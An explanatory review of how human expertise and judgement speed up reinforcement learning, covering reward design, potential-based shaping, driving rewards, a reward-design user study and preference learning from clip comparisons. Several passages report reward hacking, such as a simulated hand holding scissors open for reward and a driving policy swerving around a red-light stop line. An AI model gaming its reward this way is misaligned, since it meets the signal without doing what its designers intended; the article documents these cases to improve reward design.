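# Using human expertise and judgement to speed up reinforcement learning when rewards are hard to write

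## Why rewards are hard to write and where people can help

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called a reward that grades the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher rewards. A program that learned this way surpassed the best human Go player in 2016, and developers now routinely use the method to improve language models. In Go, the reward can be based on who wins, which the rules determine. Most everyday tasks have no such rule, so someone has to decide how to calculate the reward, and a poor choice can cause the system to learn nothing or the wrong thing. People can also help without writing a formula, by comparing two attempts, showing how to do the job, taking over when it goes wrong, or describing what a good result looks like.

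In reinforcement learning, a robot might learn to clear a table after dinner. The software that controls the robot is the *agent*, and everything it acts on (the table, the plates, the dishwasher) is the *environment*. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action using a rule called its *policy*, which is now usually a neural network. After each action, a formula or program called the *reward function* returns a number, such as +1 when a plate lands in the rack or −5 when a plate breaks. The sum of these rewards over one attempt, or *episode*, is the *return*. If the robot racks six plates and breaks one, the return is 1. Learning means changing the policy to increase the expected return.

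For tasks with no natural end, designers usually shrink distant rewards by multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γ^t, where γ is a little below 1. As a rule of thumb, an agent with γ = 0.99 effectively looks about 100 steps ahead (Roy, 2024, *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Many algorithms also estimate a *value function*, which gives the return the agent can expect from each state if it keeps to its present policy. A state in which a plate is held firmly over the rack has a higher value than one in which the plate is sliding towards the edge of the table, although the agent has not yet earned any reward in either.

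### Wrong rewards and rare rewards

A reward function can fail in two ways. It may not match the *task metric*, the measure of success the designer cares about. Or it may match the metric exactly but give rewards so rarely that the agent has nothing to learn from.

Suppose the designer gives the robot one point for every plate that leaves the table. The robot can score fastest by sweeping the plates onto the floor. This is *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward without producing the result the designer intended. Roy attributes the problem to limited foresight. A designer writes a reward that works in the situations they picture, but the agent explores far more widely and ends up in situations that nobody pictured. Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward World Models*, describe a simulated robot hand whose reward, written by a language model, included a term for how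 far a pair of scissors was open. The hand held the scissors slightly open and kept collecting reward. Rewards in established benchmarks have the same weakness. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that a simulated humanoid scripted to hop backwards or rock in place earned at least 75% of the reference reward on tasks meant to test walking and crawling.

Now suppose the robot earns one point only when the table is bare and every dish is in the rack, unbroken. This is what the household wants, and the robot can't earn the point by a trick. But a robot that starts by moving its arm at random will probably never earn it. A reward that comes only on success is called a *sparse reward*.

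How much an agent learns from a sparse reward depends on how often it already succeeds. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a video model on puzzles, rewarding it only for complete success. The model's success rate on mazes rose from 66.1% to 72.9% after 1,000 training steps. On FlowFree, a puzzle about joining coloured dots, it rose only from 2.4% to 2.5%.

Many current training methods stall when every attempt at a task fails. They run the same task several times and credit each attempt with (R − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R), where R is the attempt's reward. If every attempt fails, R equals the mean for all of them, so the policy does not move towards the goal. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, trained a small language model on household tasks in a text-only simulator, with eight attempts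 per task. In the first round, all eight attempts failed on 9 of the 16 tasks, and on 14 of 16 on a simulated shopping site. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same problem for a 14-billion-parameter model learning to repair real software. Only about 5% of its attempts passed any test, and its average reward had not improved after 146 training steps.

The usual remedy for a rare reward is a *dense reward*, which also gives credit for progress along the way. Adding such terms to speed up learning is called *reward shaping*, and writing and tuning the whole formula by hand is called *reward engineering*. But a dense reward can encourage the wrong behaviour. A robot rewarded for moving its gripper towards a plate may move it back and forth to collect the reward repeatedly. Roy describes an agent that runs in circles because it is rewarded each time it approaches its destination, and notes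 that one family of shaping terms provably leaves the best policy unchanged. Dense rewards also don't always make learning easier. In Yang and colleagues' work, a language model rewarded two robot hands for the speed at which they lifted a pot, and the signal was so erratic that learning collapsed.

### Ten correct choices in a row

An agent with a sparse reward first has to reach a success by chance, which is the problem of *exploration*. It then has to work out which of its actions produced that success, which is the problem of *credit assignment*. Marvin Minsky described credit assignment in 1961. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) illustrates it with the standard example of board games, where only the final position carries a reward and the algorithm has to pass that reward back through all the earlier moves. The value function is one way to do this. Once the agent has learned that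 a late position is valuable, it can credit the move that led there without waiting for the end of the game.

A hypothetical example shows how much a person's knowledge can help. Suppose the robot must make ten choices in a row to clear the table. Each choice has four options, only one of which is right, and the robot learns whether it has succeeded only at the end.

A blind guesser succeeds with probability (1/4)^10, or once in 1,048,576 attempts on average. At one attempt a minute, that takes about two years of continuous work. Each additional choice in the task multiplies the wait by four.

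If a person says "right" or "wrong" after every choice and the robot never repeats a mistake, it needs at most four tries per choice, so at most 40 in all and about 25 on average. An eleventh choice would add at most four more. With one *demonstration*, a recording of a person doing the task, the robot can copy the ten choices in a single pass.

Copying works this well only if the robot can reproduce the recording exactly, which real robots and many games do not allow. A demonstration can still help by giving the robot places to start. If the robot starts just before the tenth choice, with the other nine already made, it needs at most four tries to find the right option. It can then start before the ninth choice, and so on back to the beginning. Even with a reward only at the end, this takes at most 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 220 single choices, compared with about ten million for blind guessing.

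Salimans and Chen used this method in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018). They first confirmed on a toy problem that it turns exponential scaling with task length into quadratic scaling. They then applied it to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. Their agent scored 74,500, a little more than the demonstration's 71,500. But it was brittle, and its average score fell to 10,000 when they made the game repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time.

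*Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) traced slow learning mainly to the rarity of rewards rather than their lateness, using a mathematical model of an agent that pursues a target. The agent chooses a series of velocities, and most of its reward depends on where it ends up. Learning time grew exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions, because a small target in a large space is hard to hit, but it did not grow with the number of time steps. Lateness only added a fairly short phase at the end of learning, in which the agent straightened a path that already reached the target. When conditions varied a lot between episodes, the exponential slowdown became polynomial, because the variation led the agent to explore more widely for a while.

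The model probably underestimates how much late rewards hinder learning, because its equations average over a very large number of episodes, which removes the noise that makes credit assignment hard in practice. But the distinction between late and rare rewards still applies to the ten-choice task, where length makes learning harder by making success rarer. If half of all random attempts succeeded, a reward at the end would work fairly well.

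Everything above assumes that the person's judgements are right. If the person approves a wrong option at the sixth choice, the robot settles on it and never clears the table, whereas blind guessing would eventually have cleared it, though slowly.

Fan and colleagues ran a similar comparison, with software as the judge. After 60 rounds of training on the household tasks, the model that learned from the end reward alone succeeded on 32% of validation tasks. A second model also received a judgement of every step from a separate AI model, which estimated whether the step had made progress, and it reached 71%. For a third, a simple rule approved any valid step that had some effect and did not repeat an earlier one, and that model reached 12%. It had learned to look around and check what it was carrying, which satisfied the rule without helping it complete the task. The gaps are large, but their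 exact sizes are uncertain because each figure comes from a single training run.

Their shopping task revealed a problem that also matters when the judges are human. The untrained agent usually bought the wrong product, so the judge correctly gave its purchases low marks and its searches high ones. An agent trained on those marks learned to browse and to buy less, because the training compared purchases with searches. The problem went away when the researchers compared purchases only with other purchases.

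### Where human knowledge can enter

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) catalogues the ways people reveal what they want from a robot, from comparisons and demonstrations to pushing its arm aside or switching it off. In practice, people can help at five points.

| Point of entry | What it asks of the person | What it mainly draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the reward | Turn the goal into a formula, then tune it | Expertise, in the task and in programming |
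| Judging behaviour | Pick the better of two attempts (a *preference comparison*), or praise and criticise while watching (*live scoring*) | Judgement |
| Demonstrating | Do the task while a recorder runs | Expertise |
| Intervening | Watch the agent and take the controls when it errs (an *intervention*) | Both, plus constant attention |
| Criticising or setting criteria | Explain what is wrong with a result, or list in advance what a good one contains (a *rubric*) | Judgement, put into words |

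Expertise here means knowing how to do the task, and judgement means recognising when it has been done well. A dinner guest who could never program a robot arm can still see that a plate is chipped. Roy considers it one of the main attractions of reinforcement learning that the designer must be able to rate solutions but doesn't need to know one. This also allows the agent to become better than its teacher, whereas an agent that only copies demonstrations (*imitation learning*) has no reward to drive it to outperform the people it copies.

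Human judgement also has limits, mostly when quality is hard to see. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated videos of simulated robots. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 for task completion but only 0.54 for natural movement. On simple object-handling tasks, the completion ratings correlated fairly well with the benchmark's own score (0.78). The correlation was only 0.36 on tasks such as scratching a patient's arm, where success depends on contact force that a video does not show. Ratings from two people are weak evidence about people in general, but the missing force information plausibly explains the lower correlation.

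A person's judgements can train the agent directly, or they can train a *reward model*, a network that learns to predict the judgements and then supplies the reward in the person's place. Reinforcement learning with a reward learned from people's judgements of behaviour is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Jeon and colleagues showed that one formula can cover most ways people reveal a preference. It treats whatever the person did as a choice from a set of options, and assumes that the probability of choosing option c is proportional to exp(β × r(c)), where r(c) is the reward the person has in mind for c and β measures how reliably the person chooses. With β = 1 and two options whose rewards differ by 2, the person picks the better one about 88% of the time. The learner infers the rewards that would make the person's choices likely.

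In the formula, a person comparing two attempts chooses between two visible options, while a person giving a demonstration chooses, in effect, from everything they might have done. A single demonstration therefore rules out many more candidate rewards than a comparison does. But the learner has to guess what the person's options were, and a wrong guess leads to a wrong reward. For example, if the person clearing the table could not reach the top rack but the robot assumes they could, it may infer that plates do not belong there.

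### Four costs

Human help can "accelerate" learning by saving any of four things. *Environment steps* are the actions the agent takes while it learns. *Elapsed time* is the time from the start of training to a working policy. *Computation* is the processor time and the money that pays for it. *Human hours* are the time people spend writing, judging, demonstrating or supervising. On a physical robot, elapsed time grows roughly in proportion to steps because the arm's speed is limited. A simulator can run a thousand copies of the environment at once, so it can take many more steps in the same elapsed time.

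A method can need little of one of these and a lot of another. Salimans and Chen needed only about 15 minutes of recorded play, although the recording took longer to make because they used a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. Training then took two weeks on 128 graphics processors and used about 50 billion frames of the game. Fan and colleagues did better on nearly every count. On the household tasks, their step-by-step judgements cut environment steps by more than a third and shortened the run, and the service that supplied the judgements charged less than $20. However, the judge was a machine that marked every step of 128 attempts in ten seconds in each round, which a person could not have done.

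A supervisor who intervenes at the right moments keeps a robot from wasting trials, so it needs fewer of them to learn. But the supervisor has to watch the whole time. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) calls this the "human bottleneck". Fatigue and expense limit how long training can run and how many robots can take part.

Researchers also measure human time less directly than the other resources that training uses. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 studies of robots that learn from people. The most common measure of feedback was the number of pieces people gave, which eight studies reported. Five measured mental load, and one looked at timing. A count treats a two-second click and a two-minute correction as equal, so one method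 can require many times more work from people than another with the same number of labels.

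## Hand-written rewards for driving and a simple grid world

The most direct way to help a reinforcement learning agent is to write its reward function. Designers usually pick a few quantities to measure, multiply each by a weight and add up the results. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, give a typical example from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator. At each step the agent received

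r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

Here Δd is the distance gained towards the destination in metres, Δv is the change in speed in km/h, and Δc is the change in collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1. Δs is the change in the share of the car that overlaps the pavement, and Δo is the change in the share that overlaps the opposite lane.

The weights determine how much each term counts relative to the others. In this formula, the penalty for moving fully into the opposite lane equals the reward for two metres of progress. Traffic laws don't specify such numbers, so designers usually find the weights by trial and error, training an agent, watching it drive, adjusting the formula and training again.

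### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

The well-known original example of an agent running in circles to collect progress rewards is a simulated bicycle that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in 1998. They rewarded it for getting closer to a goal but did not penalise it for moving away.

A year later Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to reward progress without this risk. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is higher for more promising states. Moving from *s* to the next state *s′* then earns an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor.

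Suppose the bicycle moves between a far point with potential 0 and a near point with potential 10, and γ is 0.9. Moving closer earns 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Moving back earns 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, but this comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.9 × −10 = −9, and the loop earns 0 in total.

The same thing happens on any path. The extra rewards along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

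Every potential after the first appears twice, with opposite signs and the same power of γ, so everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). The agent can't choose where it starts, so the extra rewards shift every policy's return by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. If episodes end, a term for the final state's potential also remains, which the designer can remove by setting the potential of every final state to zero.

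Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) proved in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that this kind of shaping preserves the whole ranking of behaviours, not only which one is best, as long as the behaviours start from the same distribution of states.

Here the person contributes a guess at the value function. If the guess were perfect, the best action in each state would earn an average reward of zero and every worse action would earn less, so the agent would need to look only one step ahead. A bad guess can slow learning, but the best policy stays the same.

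Although cancelling is useful in a hint, it is harmful in a real penalty. Every term in the CARLA formula is a change, so the terms also cancel when there is no discounting. A car loses two points when it moves into the opposite lane and gets them back when it leaves, so it could drive most of the way on the wrong side of the road with no net penalty.

### What driving researchers rewarded

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them in detail, mostly by writing to the authors. They developed eight checks for a reward function. Failing any of the first four means the reward is faulty, and failing any of the others is a warning.

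| Check | Question | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward include hints about how to drive, with no guarantee that they are harmless? | 13 of 19 had shaping terms |
| Preference order | Does the reward rank drives as people would? | 7 of 9 scored a crash halfway above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | How high a chance of crashing does the reward accept? | All 9 accepted more risk than a drunk teenage driver poses |
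| Loopholes | Does a trained agent earn reward through unwanted behaviour? | No blatant cases |
| Missing outcomes | Does the reward ignore something that matters, such as comfort? | No count |
| Redundant outcomes | Does the reward count the same outcome twice? | No count |
| Trial and error | Did the designers tune the reward to improve what the agent learned? | All 8 whose authors described their process |
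| Incomplete description | Does the paper omit part of the problem, such as the length of a time step? | 9 of 10 |

The shaping terms included rewards for overtaking and penalties for changing lanes or straying from the centre of the lane. These hints are reasonable most of the time, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. One team that trained an agent on a racing game acknowledged that its cars missed the best line because the reward kept them near the middle of the track. None of the eight closely studied papers with shaping terms separated those terms from the real goal or offered a guarantee like the one above.

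The CARLA formula fails the preference check. On a one-kilometre route, a car that drives well for 500 metres and then crashes earns about 500 points for progress and loses at most 0.00002 for the damage. A parked car earns nothing, so the formula ranks crashing above staying parked. Six other rewards do the same, though one was for the racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

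The risk check calculates how likely a crash must be before staying parked scores better than driving. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a successful trip earns +10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. If the chance of a crash is *q*, driving earns an average of 10(1 − q) − 50q, or 10 − 60q, which is above zero whenever *q* is below one in six. A car that crashed on one trip in ten would still average +4, so an agent trained on this reward would learn to drive it rather than leave it parked.

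Knox and colleagues convert such thresholds into distances. They assume that a crash happens halfway through a trip, so one crash for every five successful trips means one crash per 5.5 trip lengths, or every 55 km if trips are 10 km long. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. Setting the threshold at that rate for 10 km trips would require a crash penalty of about −829,000 instead of −50.

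Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car would have been acceptable if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds.

Designers have a practical reason to keep the crash penalty low. An untrained agent crashes constantly, so a huge penalty would teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves, or starting from a policy that can already drive. Either approach would let designers set a final penalty that reflects the crash risk they accept.

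They also suggest pricing every outcome in money to avoid guessing at weights. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Someone would still have to define the outcomes. Knox and colleagues would rather use a taxi that completes half its trips and cancels the rest than one that always drops its passenger halfway, but the two score the same on a natural measure of progress, the fraction of the route completed.

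### Thirty experts and a reward with four numbers

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested people on a much easier problem than driving. They first surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. They then asked 30 people with research experience or advanced coursework in the field to write a reward for a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty.

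The grid has food in one corner and water in another, with walls in between. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, in which case it has to return to the water. The task metric is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry.

Participants chose only four numbers for the reward, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose a learning algorithm and its settings. They had an hour and could test as many combinations as they liked.

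Of the 30 participants, 16 (53%) submitted a reward that failed to encode the task. Even an agent that perfectly maximised such a reward would have done worse on the task metric than one that maximised the metric itself. Most of the rewards worked when the food and water were close together, but more than half failed when the food and water were in opposite corners.

The main cause was that participants tended to score each situation in isolation. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best (1.0) and being both was worst (−1.0). Being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3, and being thirsty but not hungry got −0.35. An agent maximises its total reward over time, so the best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking is sensible for single moments.

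A rough calculation for the hardest layout, where the food is nine steps from the water, shows why. If the agent stays at the water, hungry but not thirsty, it earns about 0.3 per step. If it goes to eat, it earns 0.3 per step on the way, 1.0 per step while eating, and −1.0 per step on the way back once it is thirsty. With five steps of eating, the trip earns 2.7 + 5 − 9 = −1.3, while staying at the water for the same 23 steps earns 6.9. The trip earns more than staying only if the agent can eat for at least 17 steps in a row, but thirst returns after about ten on average.

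Most participants (83%) described their choices this way, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up. A reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97% of participants added shaping.

Booth and colleagues also looked for *overfitting*, meaning here that a reward is tuned so closely to one algorithm or its settings that it works poorly with others. They found it in 15 of the 22 participants (68%) who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts. They counted a submitted reward as overfitted if one that the participant had tried and rejected did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. A fairly small difference of about four extra well-fed steps per 200-step episode was enough, but some gaps were much larger. With one algorithm, a participant's rejected reward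 led to about 28 well-fed steps per episode during training, compared with 0.2 for the submitted one.

A larger computer experiment supports the finding. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards for the same task, changing only the discount factor or the learning rate between runs. They ranked the rewards by how well the agents did under each setting, and the rankings were almost unrelated. Between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, their correlation was 0.07, where 1 means identical order. This makes comparisons between algorithms unreliable, since an algorithm may do better only because its designers tuned the reward on it. Designers may also have to retune the reward when the algorithm changes.

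*Inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, assumes that written rewards will be imperfect and treats them as evidence of what the designer wants. The learner infers which goals would have made the written reward a good choice in the situations the designer had in mind. It can then act cautiously in new situations where those goals conflict. Booth and colleagues' results fit this view well, since many of their participants' rewards were right for the easy layouts but wrong for the hard ones.

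### Checking a reward against an expert's ranking

A cheaper remedy is to test the formula before training anything. Muslimani and colleagues proposed a score for this, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A domain expert ranks a set of recorded behaviours from best to worst. The designer calculates the return that the proposed reward would give each recording, which produces a second ranking. The coefficient compares the two, one pair of recordings at a time:

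(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the expert's ranking. A score of 1 means full agreement, and −1 means complete reversal.

In the driving example, the reward is +10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Ranked by expected reward, a successful trip comes first (10), followed by a trip with a 10% chance of crashing (4), staying parked (0) and a certain crash (−50). A sensible person would rank staying parked above the risky trip. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The designer can also see which pair is wrong and raise the crash penalty.

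Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 practitioners, who chose the better of two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. All of them could see an expert's ranking of 12 recordings. With only the formulas and this ranking, they picked the reward that trained the better agent 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and to 95% when a chart of the two rankings was added. The researchers report a relative improvement of 41%. Participants also rated the work as less demanding with the coefficient.

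This is encouraging but limited evidence. Participants chose between finished rewards rather than writing their own. The "expert" was also unrealistically reliable because the researchers generated the ranking from the task metric. A real expert would make mistakes and would need time to watch and rank the recordings, but a few recordings might be enough. In this small domain, scores based on 12 recordings closely matched scores based on 1,200.

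### Apple's self-taught driver

The best argument for hand-written rewards is *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, a 2025 Apple paper by Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues. They trained a driving policy entirely in simulation, with no recordings of human drivers, using *self-play*, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. One neural network controlled every simulated car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian.

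The agents drove 1.6 billion km during training, or about 9,500 years of continuous driving. This took under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the researchers' estimate of less than $5 per million km, the run cost under $8,000. The reward had nine terms.

| Term | What it rewards or penalises | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reaching a waypoint or the destination | +1 |
| Collision | Hitting a vehicle or pedestrian | 0 to −3, and a further −0.1 per m/s of speed |
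| Off-road | Leaving the road | 0 to −3 |
| Red light | Crossing the stop line on red | 0 to −1 |
| Comfort | Harsh acceleration or sudden changes in it | 0 to −0.1 per step for each type of breach |
| Lane | Facing the right way and keeping near the centre | Weights of up to 0.025 |
| Speed | Moving forward at more than 2.5 m/s | Up to +0.0025 per second |
| Reversing | Driving backwards | Up to −0.0075 per second |
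| Time | Taking longer, except when stationary | −0.000025 per second |

The policy beat the best previous systems on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. It scored 93.8 on nuPlan, against 92.2 for the best earlier system, and also led on CARLA and on Waymax, a simulator that replays recorded traffic. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios. The researchers reviewed all of them and judged that the policy was at fault and could have avoided the crash in only five.

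In a separate test, in which every simulated driver was a cautious copy of the same policy, the agents averaged over 3 million km between incidents. That is more than three times the average distance between police-reported crashes for American drivers, but the conditions were much easier. Real drivers share the road with strangers and have to work out where everything is from what they can see, while Apple's policy received the positions of nearby vehicles directly. It has also been tested only in simulation. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to policies that drive from simulated camera views, though these policies learn by imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

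By Knox and colleagues' standards, this reward is obviously faulty because it contains several shaping terms and favors driving even when the risk of a crash is high. At the strictest setting, a collision at 10 m/s loses 4 points and reaching a goal earns 1. Ignoring the smaller terms, driving on a single-goal trip therefore scores better than parking until the chance of a crash exceeds one in five. Yet the trained policy rarely crashes. The likely explanation is that the check measures which risks are worth taking under the reward when the agent must choose between progress and safety, and an agent with enough practice can usually have both. Even a modest penalty is then enough to make it avoid crashes.

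That practice was feasible because simulated crashes hurt nobody. Many of the harder skills, such as merging several lanes of traffic into one, became reliable only after 90 million to 1.6 billion km of simulated driving. Few tasks have a simulator this fast and this close to the real problem.

The designers also didn't have to find exact weights. For each agent in each episode, they drew most of the weights at random from the ranges in the table and gave the agent its own weights as input. A single network learned many driving styles, from cautious to reckless, and the designers could pick one after training without retraining. The variety also made the traffic less predictable, since no agent could see the others' weights. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward "minimalistic". Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of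 human data*, cite the same reward as an example of labour-intensive engineering, with nine individually tuned terms. Both descriptions are partly right, because people chose the terms and the ranges but left most of the exact values open until after training.

The designers put some of their knowledge into the simulator rather than the reward formula. They limited red lights to ten seconds because discounting makes later rewards count for less. With their discount factor of 0.999 and steps of 0.3 seconds, a ten-second wait reduces the value of later rewards by about 3%, while a one-minute wait would reduce it by about 18%. If the wait were long enough, running the light would give the agent a higher return. The policy learned to stop at short lights and also stopped at the longer ones in the benchmarks.

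The team also trained many earlier policies, watched videos of them crashing and fixed the software bugs that caused some of the crashes. The cost of the final run doesn't include those policies or the team's time. This was still trial and error, but much of the effort went into correcting the simulator.

### Attempts to repeat it or simplify it

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach and reward on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Of their networks, the one that did better on most safety measures was about a tenth the size of Apple's and trained on 57 years of driving, compared with 9,500 for Apple's. It scored 29 out of 100 on one set of CARLA routes, where Apple's policy scored 93.

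The policy also sometimes avoided the penalty for running a red light by swerving into the oncoming lane and around the stop line, which the simulator drew only across the lane entering the junction. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers examined. Most of the rest occurred because their rule differed from CARLA's on cars that had already crossed the line when the light changed.

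Sisask and colleagues believe they modelled red lights in much the same way as Apple's designers, but Apple's policy ran very few of them. They don't know why the results differ. Their network, map and amount of training all differed from Apple's, so the comparison can't isolate the cause, but it suggests that copying a successful reward is not enough to reproduce the result.

Sisask and colleagues also found some of the behaviour they wanted hard to express as a reward. They could not come up with a general rule for deciding whether a car had given way at a junction, which a human driver can usually see at once. They suggest learning such behaviour from recordings of people.

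Cornelisse and colleagues replaced the engineered reward with a simple one that gave +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They then trained a small imitation policy on 30 minutes of human driving and, during self-play, penalised the agent for straying from this policy's choices. In tests among replayed human traffic, the agent caused a collision in 0.7% of scenarios, compared with 2.1% for self-play with the simple reward alone. Training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

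With the recordings, however, the agent left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenarios instead of 0.6%, and its overall success rate barely changed, at 96.8% against 96.7%. The comparison was with a simple reward, not Apple's carefully engineered one, so it shows that half an hour of human driving can make an agent trained on a simple reward safer around other cars, but not that it can replace careful reward engineering.

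## Comparing short clips: the backflip, the Ant robot and the Enduro racing game

People can often recognise good behaviour that they can't write a rule for, such as giving way at a junction. One way to use that ability is to show a person two short clips of an agent and ask which is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and agents that play Atari games this way in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017).

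This kind of agent needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could watch. So the researchers trained a reward model on people's answers, and people judged less than 1% of the agent's experience.

### From a choice between clips to a reward

The method has two neural networks, a policy and a reward model, and three processes that run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the reward that the reward model predicts.
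2. The software takes pairs of clips from this behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and sends them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. The reward model trains on all the answers so far.

The reward model has to turn a choice between two clips into a reward for every step. It predicts a reward for each step and adds these up to get a total for each clip, R₁ and R₂. The predicted probability that the person will prefer clip 1 is

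P(1 over 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 to turn paired comparisons into scores. Jeon and colleagues' formula reduces to it for a choice between two clips when β is 1. Developers later used it to train language models on people's choices between answers.

Training adjusts the predicted rewards to make the person's actual choices as likely as possible, by minimising

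loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(1 over 2) + μ₂ log P(2 over 1)]

The sum runs over all the pairs. If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If they chose clip 2, μ₁ is 0 and μ₂ is 1. For a tie, both are 0.5. The researchers discarded pairs the person could not compare.

Suppose the model predicts a total reward of 3 for the first clip and 2 for the second. The formula gives a probability of e³/(e³ + e²), or 73%, that the person will prefer the first clip. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the prediction to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 71%. If the person chooses the first clip, the loss is about 0.35. If they choose the second, it is about 1.23, and training lowers the predicted rewards in the first clip and raises those in the second.

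The 10% allowance matters most when the model is confident. If the two clips' totals are 10 and 0 and the person presses the wrong key, the plain formula gives a loss of 10, so one slip could outweigh many correct answers. With the allowance, the loss from a single answer can't exceed about 3.

The researchers trained several reward models, usually three, each on a different random sample of people's answers, and used the average of their predictions as the policy's reward. To avoid wasting people's time on easy comparisons, the software drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and showed people the ones on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

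### Learning without seeing the score

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games that already had rewards. They hid the rewards from the agent and used them only to measure the results. They blacked out the score on the Atari screens. They also stopped ending episodes when a robot fell over, since ending them early would have given the agent a hint about what counts as failure.

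For comparison, the researchers trained some agents on the real reward and others on *synthetic labels*, which a program produced by picking whichever clip had the higher real reward. Contractors provided most of the human labels, taking three to five seconds per answer and 30 minutes to five hours per task.

With 700 labels, the agents did nearly as well in all the robot tasks as agents trained on the real reward. Human labels were at best as efficient as synthetic ones, and at worst it took twice as many to get the same result.

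The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human labels, agents learned a lot in most games and often did about as well as agents trained with 40% fewer synthetic labels. Training on synthetic labels matched or came close to training on the real score in BeamRider and Pong, but never matched it in Space Invaders or Breakout. The human results are less certain because each comes from a single run, while the others are averages of three or five.

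The longer version of the paper, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), estimates that an Atari run cost about $25 for computing and $36 for five hours of labour at the US minimum wage. The reward model cut the number of human judgements by a factor of roughly a thousand compared with having people judge every step. The researchers did not aim to make the agent learn faster than it would have from the real reward, and it did so only in Ant and Enduro.

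### Why people did better on Ant and Enduro

Ant is a simulated four-legged robot that has to move to the right as fast as possible. It learned significantly better from human labels than from synthetic ones. The instructions in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* help explain why. They told contractors to check first whether each robot was upright, and to compare speed only if both or neither were. The built-in reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less. Whoever wrote the instructions therefore deserves some of the credit, because they gave the contractors a hint about how the robot should walk.

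In Enduro, the player has to overtake other cars. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes anyone, so the standard algorithm learned little from the game's score. Synthetic labels had the same problem because they came from that score. If the agent passes no cars in either clip, the program that generates the labels has no basis for preferring the clip in which the agent is catching up.

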